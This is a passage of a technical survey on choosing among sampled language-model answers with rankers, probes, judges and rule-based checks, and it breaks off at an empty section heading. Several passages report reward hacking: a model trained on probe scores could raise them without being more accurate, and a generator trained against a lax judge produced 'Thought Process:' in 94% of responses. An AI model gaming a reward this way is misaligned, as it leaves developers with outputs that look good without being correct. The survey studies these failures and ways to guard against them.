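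An entailment model can compare the candidates with one another. Urlana and colleagues' system first uses entailment and contradiction scores to classify each answer as accurate or hallucinated. If fewer than half of the answers count as hallucinated, it returns the one with the highest value of

0.3 × (entailment between question and answer) + 0.7 × (average entailment with the other answers)

Otherwise it returns the answer with the lowest contradiction score. Agreement among the answers has the larger weight, so the system works much like a majority vote that can handle different wordings, and it will tend to return a false answer if most samples share it. It also assesses hallucination for the question as a whole, not for the answer it returns. Entailment models are small, but ten answers require up to 90 comparisons with one another and ten more with the question.

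A judge that writes out its reasoning can work through a solution before giving a verdict. Developers can turn such a judge into a ranker by training it. *AgentV-RL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the true label and −1 when it does not. Training skips cases in which all the model's attempts earn the same reward, because they are too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

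On a mathematics test with 128 candidate answers per problem, an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters chose the right answer 45.2% of the time. A trained verifier based on a Llama 3 model of the same size did so 60.6% of the time. The trained verifier also works as an agent, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

Written verdicts are most useful for answers that can't be checked by matching a final number. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains a model to judge mathematical proofs in ordinary language, again by rewarding correct verdicts. On 18 competition problems with 48 candidate proofs each, its 8-billion-parameter version selected better proofs than the model it started from and was competitive with closed commercial judges. The method is slow because the judge must write an analysis of every candidate.

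A probe takes the least compute to run because it uses activations the generator has already computed. Li and Zhu's probe, HSRM, takes the last layer's activations at the end of each reasoning step and passes them through a network of about 2 million parameters. They tested it with four sizes of Qwen3 on four mathematics benchmarks, having it choose among eight solutions each time. It matched or beat a text-based ranker with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations of model size and benchmark. On school arithmetic it nearly matched a reward model with 7 billion parameters, but the larger model was better on the harder benchmarks, especially competition problems.

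The advantage seems to come from reading the generator's activations. When Li and Zhu compared inputs, a ranker that read only text had a within-question AUROC of 0.519, close to chance, and did much worse than every version that read activations. The text may still contain the necessary information, since the 7-billion-parameter model also reads only text. A small ranker may be unable to follow the mathematics by itself, whereas the generator's activations already contain the results of a much larger computation.

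| Design | What it reads | What it learns from | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Text of the question and answer | Correctness labels or preferences | One pass per candidate, often through a large model |
| Entailment model | Pairs of short texts | General examples of entailment, plus labelled answers if it feeds a classifier | Many passes through a small model, rising with the square of the number of candidates |
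| Reasoning judge | Text, which it analyses in writing | Nothing if only prompted; correct verdicts if trained | A written analysis of each candidate |
| Probe | The generator's activations | Labelled answers from the same generator | Very little |

### Choosing among sampled corrections

Probes can also choose between ways of correcting an answer. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, describe a system that finds doubtful claims in a model's writing, asks the model to reconsider them and uses probes to pick the best response. They built it around Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

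The system has four probes. One marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. When that estimate passes a threshold, the model rereads the claim in a separate context and maintains, retracts or corrects it. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections. Retractions and corrections need separate probes because a good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction also has to supply a true replacement.

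The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, which searched the web to check the claims and also graded the retractions and corrections. The probes learned to predict these grades from Gemma's activations, at far lower cost.

The researchers then used the probes as a reward for reinforcement learning. Each response's reward was its probe score multiplied by two grades from the original Gemma, one for readability and one for staying on topic, so a response had to do well on all three. Another term kept the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, so that the model did not simply retract everything. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Grading the same responses using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

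A model that learns from a probe's scores may learn to raise those scores without becoming more accurate. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose activations training could not change. The probes still picked good responses after training, which suggests that the precaution worked, at least for the 360 steps they ran.

When the model is in use, it writes *n* responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote decides which action to take, and the matching probe chooses among the responses that take it. For example, if 20 of 32 responses offer a correction and 12 a retraction, the correction probe scores the 20 corrections and the system returns the one with the highest score. In a separate test, the researchers drew up to 256 responses per claim from the original Gemma and compared selection by the probes with selection by Gemma,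 which graded its own responses from 1 to 10. Selection by the probes improved as *n* grew, while selection by Gemma improved only slightly. At 256 responses, the probes' selections resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of its responses that the model cannot produce when asked. But they trained their probes on thousands of Gemini's grades and did not train the judge. A text-based ranker trained on the same grades would be a fairer comparison.

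With 32 responses per claim, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of that did not come from selection:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The retrained model makes fewer errors in its first draft | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its own text makes the model more careful afterwards | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the errors they address | 13 |

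Selection mainly affects the 13 points in the last row, and removing it reduced the total only slightly. Leaving the corrections out of the text as the model wrote cut the total to 31%. The original Gemma, with no reinforcement learning, achieved a similar reduction when the system flagged its errors and inserted corrections as it wrote.

Selection can only help with hallucinations that the system detects, and it caught 56% of the retrained model's. It corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Overall, it corrected about 12% of all the model's hallucinations and properly retracted about 20%. About one in seven flagged claims was not a hallucination.

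Gemini also labeled the final evaluation data, using the same prompts and tools as for the training data. If it mislabels some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the mistake and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed little, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Answers with inserted corrections contained about 7% fewer factual claims, and repeated corrections occasionally made the text break down.

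### Selection without a trained ranker

A ranker has to beat methods that need no training, such as a majority vote, which returns the most common answer among the candidates. A majority vote takes almost no computation beyond generating the candidates, but it requires answers short enough to match, and it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

Self-certainty uses the probabilities that the generator computes as it writes. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed it as a substitute for reward models that also works on open-ended tasks, where a majority vote has nothing to count. They report that its results keep improving with more samples, as those of reward models do. In the version that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested, the certainty of a token is

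−(1/*K*) Σⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

where the *p*ⱼ are the probabilities of the *K* most likely tokens at that point. If the top three probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the result for *K* = 3 is 3.08. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.11. The measure is high when one token stands far above the alternatives, because the alternatives then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. Averaging over the tokens of an answer gives its score.

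Zhou and colleagues compared four measures of this kind, including self-certainty, on five reasoning models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. For every model, each measure was better at identifying which questions the model could answer than which of its answers to the same question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at identifying the right answers to a given question.

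This is partly because certainty also depends on the kind of text. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation have higher certainty than words on average. The later pieces of a long word also have higher certainty than the first, since the first piece makes the rest easy to predict. An answer with more formulas can therefore score higher without being more likely to be right.

Certainty can also be used to weight votes. Suppose four of five candidates give the same wrong answer with a certainty of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a certainty of 2. Picking the highest score returns the right answer, but the weighted vote returns the wrong one, 4 to 2. Voting accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a score ranks answers.

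Zhou and colleagues used certainty at the start of an answer, which mostly reflects the difficulty of the question, to decide how many samples to draw. They then weighted the votes by certainty near the end, which is more informative about the answer itself. Compared with a majority vote over 256 samples, this method generated 82% fewer tokens but raised accuracy only slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%.

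### Why a good detector can be a poor selector

Zhou and colleagues use an easy question and a hard one to show how a detector with a high AUROC can be useless for choosing an answer. The model answers each question ten times, getting nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. The detector scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0, so its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either question.

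The two questions together have ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 81 pairs, a right answer to the easy question scores higher than a wrong answer to the hard one. In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question and tie, so each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the wrong answer to the easy question scores higher than the right answer to the hard one. The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90.

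The detector gives every answer to the same question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. A system that used it to choose an answer would have to pick at random, and would be right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. Its average of 50% is the same as it would get by drawing a single sample, while an oracle would answer both questions correctly.

Training with cross-entropy can produce a detector like this. If it gives the easy question's answers a probability of 0.9 and the hard question's 0.1, its average cross-entropy is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by always giving 0.5. Its Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from the same question would be 0.69, the same as for a ranker that gives both answers in each pair the same score.

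The well-calibrated probes that Xi and colleagues trained on factual questions come close to this pattern. Their pooled AUROC was up to 0.95, but on questions where the ten sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, their within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Scoring each answer by how many samples agreed with it gave 0.637 and 0.669, respectively. The table shows the results for Qwen, with accuracy measured when each method chooses among 32 samples.

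| Benchmark | Pooled AUROC of probe | Within-question AUROC of probe | Accuracy choosing by probe | Accuracy of majority vote | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

Choosing answers with the probe scored nearly the same as taking a majority vote. For Ministral, the majority vote scored higher on three of the four benchmarks and 0.1 points lower on the other. Both methods scored well below the oracle, so the candidates often included a correct answer that neither method chose.

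The training data probably explains part of this. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen's probe with cross-entropy on 9,987 answers, about one per question. The training set would therefore have contained few, if any, questions with both a right and a wrong answer. The probe could lower its loss a great deal by learning which questions the model tended to answer correctly. That is a good thing to learn for calibrated confidence, which was the main aim of the work.

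Xi and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen to state the probe's confidence in words. With 16 sampled answers per TriviaQA question, the answer with the highest stated confidence was right 77.8% of the time, the majority vote 78.6% and the confidence-weighted vote 79.1%. Weighting by confidence scored highest, but its lead over the plain majority vote is too small to be reliable.

### Contrasting answers and simple baselines

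One remedy is to train on contrasting answers to the same question, as Li and Zhu did. Gekhman and colleagues did too, which may be why their probe beat a majority vote while Xi's nearly tied with one. But the two studies also differ in other ways.

Training a ranker on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question keeps it from using question difficulty as a shortcut, but it can still use differences in form between the answers. Kirin's experiments show how misleading these differences can be. They used Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token, and sampled four answers to each logic puzzle. For 39 of the test puzzles, the four included both right and wrong answers. A probe on the model's activations picked a right answer for 34 of these, while random choice would average 23. The probe could have relied on differences in form, so this result alone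 isn't strong evidence that the activations indicate which answer is right.

Kirin then tried a selector that used only features such as the length of the answer, whether it had a final-answer line and whether it had hit the length limit, instead of the activations. It picked correctly 35 times. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one sample never gave a readable answer, usually because it hit the length limit. In 26 of the 39, a rule-based check that rejected those samples would have been enough to guarantee a correct choice.

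To remove this shortcut, Kirin resampled until all four answers to each question were readable. On the 32 questions that then had both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right answer 27 times and the selector based on form did so 24 times, while random picks would average 20.7. A lead of three questions is too small to show whether the probe used something beyond form, though it may well have.

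A related experiment tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. In 73 pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A classifier that only counted words in the same text did so 75% of the time. Kirin found a likely reason in a set of 237 pairs, where the wrong attempt usually stated its answer first. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened and 52% of the others. It seems to have detected signs, also visible in the text, that the model was about to answer too soon.

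Evaluations should therefore compare a ranker with the simplest plausible alternatives: a majority vote, answer length, token probability and a plain text classifier. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares its selector with a majority vote and with a rule that returns the answer with the shortest reasoning. It also counts only questions whose 32 samples include both right and wrong answers, since every selector gets the same result on the rest. In Xi's data, only about a quarter of the questions had both right and wrong answers among ten samples, so averaging accuracy over all questions can make a good selector and a poor one look almost the same.

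If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a ranker can do well by memorising the question. Kirin found that this had inflated results in earlier work on the same model, as had testing a pairwise ranker only on pairs with the better answer first. Splitting the data by question fixes the first error. To fix the second, Kirin's ranking probe scores a pair as *w* · (*h*_A − *h*_B), where *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations for the two answers and *w* is a list of learned weights. Swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the score, so their order doesn't affect which one the probe ranks higher.

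## Rule-based checks alongside a model judge

A ranker only estimates whether an answer is right, but rule-based checks can verify some aspects of the answer exactly. Combining these checks with a ranker or a judge works best when the checks and the model make different mistakes.

### What code can settle

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a quotation to its source | The source contains these words | Whether the words support the claim, and whether the source is right |
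| Looking up a cited paper, court case or software package | A database lists it | Whether it says or does what the answer claims |
| Redoing the arithmetic | The result follows from the figures | Whether they were the right figures |
| Running a program's tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Checking a formal proof, for example in Lean | The formal statement is proved | Whether that statement expresses the original problem |

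The judge handles most of the last column. In the earlier example, a local history page contains the sentence "Trams crossed it until 1950." An answer that dates the bridge to 1950 can quote this sentence word for word and pass the first check.

A look-up can catch errors only in the fields it compares. If it checked only a paper's identifier, it would pass the references Topaz and colleagues found that pointed to a real paper but listed invented co-authors.

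*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses code to compare dates, identifiers and numbers exactly, and a neural network to score how similar two passages of prose are in meaning. The exact checks are needed because two sentences that differ only in the year can still score as very similar.

Rule-based checks can also fail to reach a verdict. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) compared ways of finding memory errors in programs. CPAchecker, a formal verification tool, made no mistakes but left 247 cases undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, found 1,262 faulty cases and missed only 4, but it also raised 354 false alarms. A system that uses a tool like CPAchecker needs a policy for undecided cases, because passing them lets more errors through and failing them discards good answers.

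### Verbatim quotations in GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, an early system to combine a strict rule with a learned ranker. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, then a 280-billion-parameter language model writes many candidates, each based on one of the retrieved pages. A candidate consists of an answer, the page's title and a quotation from the page.

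The rule applies while the model writes. Special symbols mark the start and end of a quotation, and between them the program allows only text that matches the page exactly. After fine-tuning, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without this constraint.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model then picks the best candidate. It learned from 33,242 comparisons in which people chose between two answers to the same question. It also learned to predict whether raters would find an answer both plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true). Like the raters, it received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

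The table shows how often raters found the chosen answer both plausible and supported. Natural Questions has mostly short factual answers, while ELI5 questions require explanations.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Model with reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
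| Model with reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Selection added almost 30 points to the fine-tuned model's score on Natural Questions, bringing it close to the 83.5% scored by answers and evidence that people had chosen. The tests used only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. Reinforcement learning helped when the system generated only one answer but may have hurt selection on Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that this training made the candidate answers less varied.

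Forcing the model to quote exactly was not enough to make most of its answers plausible and supported. When the researchers did this with the original model, prompted with a few examples, only 20.7% of its ELI5 answers met that standard. An exact quotation can also fail to support the answer. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines that contain no date.

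GopherCite's reward model could judge whether a quotation supported an answer, but not whether the source was literally true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A true answer was harder to support with a quotation because few pages state that the drink does not give people wings.

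### Three ways to combine a check with a ranker

Most systems run rule-based checks on candidates after the model has written them. A system can use the results to remove failures before ranking, to give the ranker an extra input, or to veto the ranker's top candidate.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and each candidate answer must quote the local history page, which reads "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1921." The rule-based check passes an answer only if its quote matches the page exactly. In earlier tests, this check passed 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

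| Candidate | Answer | Quotation | Check | Ranker's estimate | Estimate with check as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1921 | "The bridge opened to traffic in May, 1921" | Fail (added comma) | 90% | 69% |
| B | 1912 | "The bridge opened in spring 1912" | Fail (invented) | 60% | 27% |
| C | 1950 | "Trams crossed it until 1950" | Pass | 30% | 63% |
| D | 1931 | "Peter Lang alone designed it" | Pass | 10% | 31% |

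A right answer is four times as likely as a wrong one to pass this check, so a pass multiplies the odds of being right by four. A failure divides them by four. Candidate A fails, so its odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. This assumes that the ranker is calibrated and that its mistakes are independent of the check's. A ranker trained with the check result as an input can instead learn from data how much weight to give it.

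The filter removes A and B, and the system returns C, which is wrong. With the check as an input, A keeps the highest estimate and the system returns the right year. The veto rejects A, and the system either gives no answer or draws more candidates.

A veto could also move down the ranked list until a candidate passes. If the ranker scores each candidate separately, this returns C, just as the filter does, because removing failures before or after ranking leaves the same candidate on top. A filter leaves the ranker fewer candidates to score, which helps when the check is a quick text comparison. When each check means running a long set of tests, a veto helps more because checking stops at the first candidate that passes.

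Using the check as an input risks returning a false answer. If A's answer had been false and its quotation invented, the exact match would have failed in the same way and the system would still have returned A. It is therefore better to use a check as a filter when a failure proves that something is wrong, as when a program imports a package that does not exist, and as an input when a failure is only weak evidence. In this case, the simplest remedy is to make the code ignore punctuation, so that A passes and all three methods return 1921.

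Strict filters also need more candidates. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a system that keeps sampling until a check accepts an answer. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the average number of draws is

1 / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false acceptance rates. If 20% of candidates are right, the check in the example needs about three draws, and half of the answers it accepts are right. A stricter check that passes 40% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones needs about ten draws, but 83% of the answers it accepts are right.

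A strict filter can make results worse when there is only one candidate. Iyengar reports a software-repair test in which a language model scored each proposed fix. With one attempt per problem, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no second attempt to replace the correct fixes it discarded.

### Running code before ranking in T1

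*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tests a filter for small language models, which make many arithmetic mistakes and often miss them when checking a solution. In the main tests, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. It also wrote up to four short Python programs to check each solution. A solution passed the filter if it passed at least one of these checks.

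The system multiplied the result of this check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, by a ranker's score. It then added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. In this test the ranker was a judge that the researchers had trained to write out its assessment. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
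|---|---|
| One solution | 27.0% |
| Majority vote | 45.8% |
| Trained judge | 45.4% |
| Trained judge in two stages, without code | 46.0% |
| Code filter, then trained judge | 50.6% |

The fourth row shows that a second stage of checking helped little when the same kind of judge did it. The gain came from running code. The code check also contributed more than a different ranker, which scored each step of a solution. That ranker alone reached 47.4% accuracy, the code check alone reached 52.4%, and the two together reached 53.2%.

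In one example, a solution doubled 37 and wrote 374. The model judge approved every step, but a program solved the equation itself and rejected the answer. The code also made mistakes. In another example, a program discarded a correct solution because it failed to recognize that two expressions written in different forms were equal. Adding the code raised the share of approved solutions that were correct from 62% to 77%, but lowered the share of correct solutions that were approved from 78% to 74%.

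The filter helped most on problems that depend on calculation. Accuracy fell on geometry and on the hardest problems, and the benefit was smaller with larger judges. Models that already calculate reliably would probably gain less. Kang and colleagues also tried a version for factual questions, which compared solutions with three retrieved Wikipedia passages instead of running code. The gains were less consistent because the passages varied in quality.

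### When two checks are better than one

Suppose one check accepts 10% of wrong answers and another accepts 20%. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 2% of wrong answers will pass both. The true figure is

10% × (share of the wrong answers accepted by the first check that the second also accepts)

If one check accepts 10% of wrong answers and a second accepts 20%, both accept the same wrong answer 2% of the time only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second check accepts 20% of the wrong answers the first one misses. If the second check accepts all of those, 10% of wrong answers still get through, the same as with the first check alone.

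Checks can share mistakes because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two checks each accept 40% of wrong answers on the harder half of the questions and none on the easier half. Each accepts 20% on average, so multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 4% of wrong answers pass both checks. But even if the checks are independent on each question, 16% of wrong answers on the harder half pass both, or 8% overall.

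False rejections also add up. If five independent checks each pass 90% of right answers, only 59% of right answers pass all five. A new check is therefore worth adding only if it catches errors that the others miss. The T1 results suggest that running code after a model judge is more likely to catch such errors than consulting a second, similar judge.

### Where rules go wrong

Rules that require a fixed answer format often reject right answers. The reference solutions in GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems that Cobbe and colleagues used for their ranker, end with four hash signs followed by a number. A program that searches for this pattern will miss the answer in "so she has 18 eggs left". A looser program that takes the last number in the text will find the 18, but it may pick the wrong number if a remark follows the answer.

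*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checks that supply rewards during training. Most of these checks compare a response with a known answer, which a system choosing among candidates does not have. The survey is still relevant because it shows how hard it is for code to recognise an answer, and a majority vote depends on similar code to decide which candidates agree.

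On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers recognised only 86–93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they recognised 35–58% of right answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. Another audit tested four configurations of popular mathematics checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of right answers. One configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and another only 53.8%. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures counted.

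Tests of computer programs more often accept wrong answers, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Iyengar measured how often the original tests for a set of programming problems passed programs that failed more thorough tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler errors, so a developer who changes the generator should measure again how often the check accepts wrong answers.

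Checks written by a model can have these problems too. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that check the work of AI agents, then ran those programs on 1,566 cases that they should have accepted. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of the cases, or 35%, and those by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 31%. Programs by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, rejected 23% but gave no usable verdict on another 9%.

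### Where judges go wrong

A judge can recognise an answer in any wording, but irrelevant features can influence its verdict. When it compares two answers, it may favour one position. A developer can check for this by asking again with the order reversed, and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias, but a judge may still prefer longer answers because they look more thorough. Judges also prefer their own output, and Queen and Zou found that this preference is growing. It matters more when a system mixes candidates from several models, including the judge, than when the same model wrote them all.

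Some judges approve answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi tested responses consisting only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening, such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. These models are old, and an ordinary generator rarely produces such answers. The weakness becomes serious when developers train a generator to produce answers the judge accepts. In one training run, 94% of responses became "Thought Process:". A rule that rejects responses without an answer would catch this particular failure.

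*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares rules and a model judge on the same answers and shows them making opposite errors. A strict script rejected the correct answer "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put a box around it to mark it as the final result. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, accepted that answer but also gave credit for one that listed only part of the required set. The paper's method starts from the rule's verdict and uses a model's score to make finer distinctions. This resembles the second arrangement in the bridge example, where the check is an input to the ranker.

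### Comparing rules, judges and hybrids

The next table gives acceptance rates. The first two rows come from a study of MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite. The others come from *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), which tested ways of finding faults in mathematical descriptions of planning problems.

| Task | Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
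|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rule-based checker | 89.6% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Model judge | 83.8% | 66.4% rejected, 33.6% accepted |
| Planning problems | Set of automatic tests | 100% | 52.3% |
| Planning problems | Qwen judge | 46.7% | 12.9% |
| Planning problems | DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, asked once | 80.0% | 8.3% |
| Planning problems | DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, majority of five | 88.3% | 6.8% |

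The rule was clearly better on the mathematics problems, where it could compare each response with a known answer. The results on the planning problems were less clear. The automatic tests accepted 100% of the sound examples, but those examples had already passed the same tests, so this is not new evidence. The tests also missed about half of the faults, though some of those could not affect any decision. The Qwen judge caught most faults but rejected more than half of the sound examples. The DeepSeek judge did well on both faulty and sound examples, and asking it five times helped.

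A hybrid can save money by sending only some answers to the model. In one system that Gupta and Joshi survey, a small model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. Using this hybrid as the training reward raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points over the rules alone, while each training step took 6% longer. Another hybrid raised accuracy by 2.3 points but made training take 25.7% longer. These gains are much smaller than the differences in the checkers' own accuracy might suggest.

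A similar approach works well for software bugs. Programs that scan code for bugs raise many false alarms, and *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that combining a language model with further code analysis removed 94–98% of them while keeping most of the real bugs. The most expensive model cost about $0.12 per warning. But a model that reviews only rejected answers cannot catch wrong answers that the rules accept, which requires reviewing the answers that pass, as the judge does in T1.

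### Panels of judges

Model judges often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them is less reliable than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this with ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models two prompts. The judges were asked to pick the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together.

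With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten judges this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, so it does not mean that any 3.5 judges would be as accurate as the panel. If *ρ* stays at 0.206, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than five.

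Better judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with the five open-weight ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8. This larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so the added independence did not make up for including weaker judges. It did on a second set of comparisons, about safety, where the larger panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three.

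Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence among nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

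Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of sentences on which people also disagreed, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation between the judges' errors. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

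Without labelled examples, a developer can't find out which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice. Panels can also help when each member is weak or sees different evidence. When Yang and colleagues removed the vote among several models from their system for checking image descriptions, its combined F1 score fell from 83.0 to 77.6. The system also used a specialised tool, an object detector, to check whether the things in a description were in the picture.

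### When asking again lowers precision

A system can also put the same candidate to a judge several times, or to several judges, and accept it if most of the verdicts are favourable. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this helps. Let *T*ₖ be the share of right candidates that a majority of *k* calls accepts, and *F*ₖ the share of wrong ones, with *k* odd. If a fraction *p* of the candidates are right, the share of accepted candidates that are right is

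*pT*ₖ / (*pT*ₖ + (1 − *p*)*F*ₖ)

This is the precision ceiling, which limits accuracy however many candidates the system draws. For a given question, asking *k* times instead of once lowers the ceiling exactly when

*F*ₖ / *F*₁ > *T*ₖ / *T*₁

In other words, voting does harm when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

If half the candidates are right and each call to the judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time, a majority of three independent calls accepts it 97.2% of the time, or 1.08 times as often. When each call accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time, the majority accepts it only 21.6% of the time, and the precision ceiling rises from 75% to 82%. When each call accepts a wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority accepts it 78.4% of the time, or 1.12 times as often. This increase is larger than the one for right answers,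 so the ceiling falls from 56.3% to 55.4%. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so a wrong answer convincing enough to pass most single calls passes more often.

Iyengar tested this on public data in which eight language models had judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to one of the eight at random. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers is proportionally larger, so the condition for harm holds. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

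On MATH-500, nine calls lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved. The share of problems the system answered correctly changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls mainly wasted money.

On GPQA's science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of right ones by 7%. The precision ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and its average increased from 56.9% to 63.8%. The system's accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

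On GPQA, the gain from using 64 candidates was about half the forecast based on the judges' average acceptance rates, because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. The best selection method also differed between GPQA and MATH-500. On MATH-500, returning the candidate with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many judges and reward models, gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges' votes. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43%, less than the 46–49% from asking a single judge once.

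## How selection errors change with the number of candidates

Drawing more candidates raises coverage but also gives the system more wrong answers to choose from. Whether the error rate falls depends on how the system picks an answer and on which wrong answers get past its check or ranker.

### Choosing at random among accepted candidates

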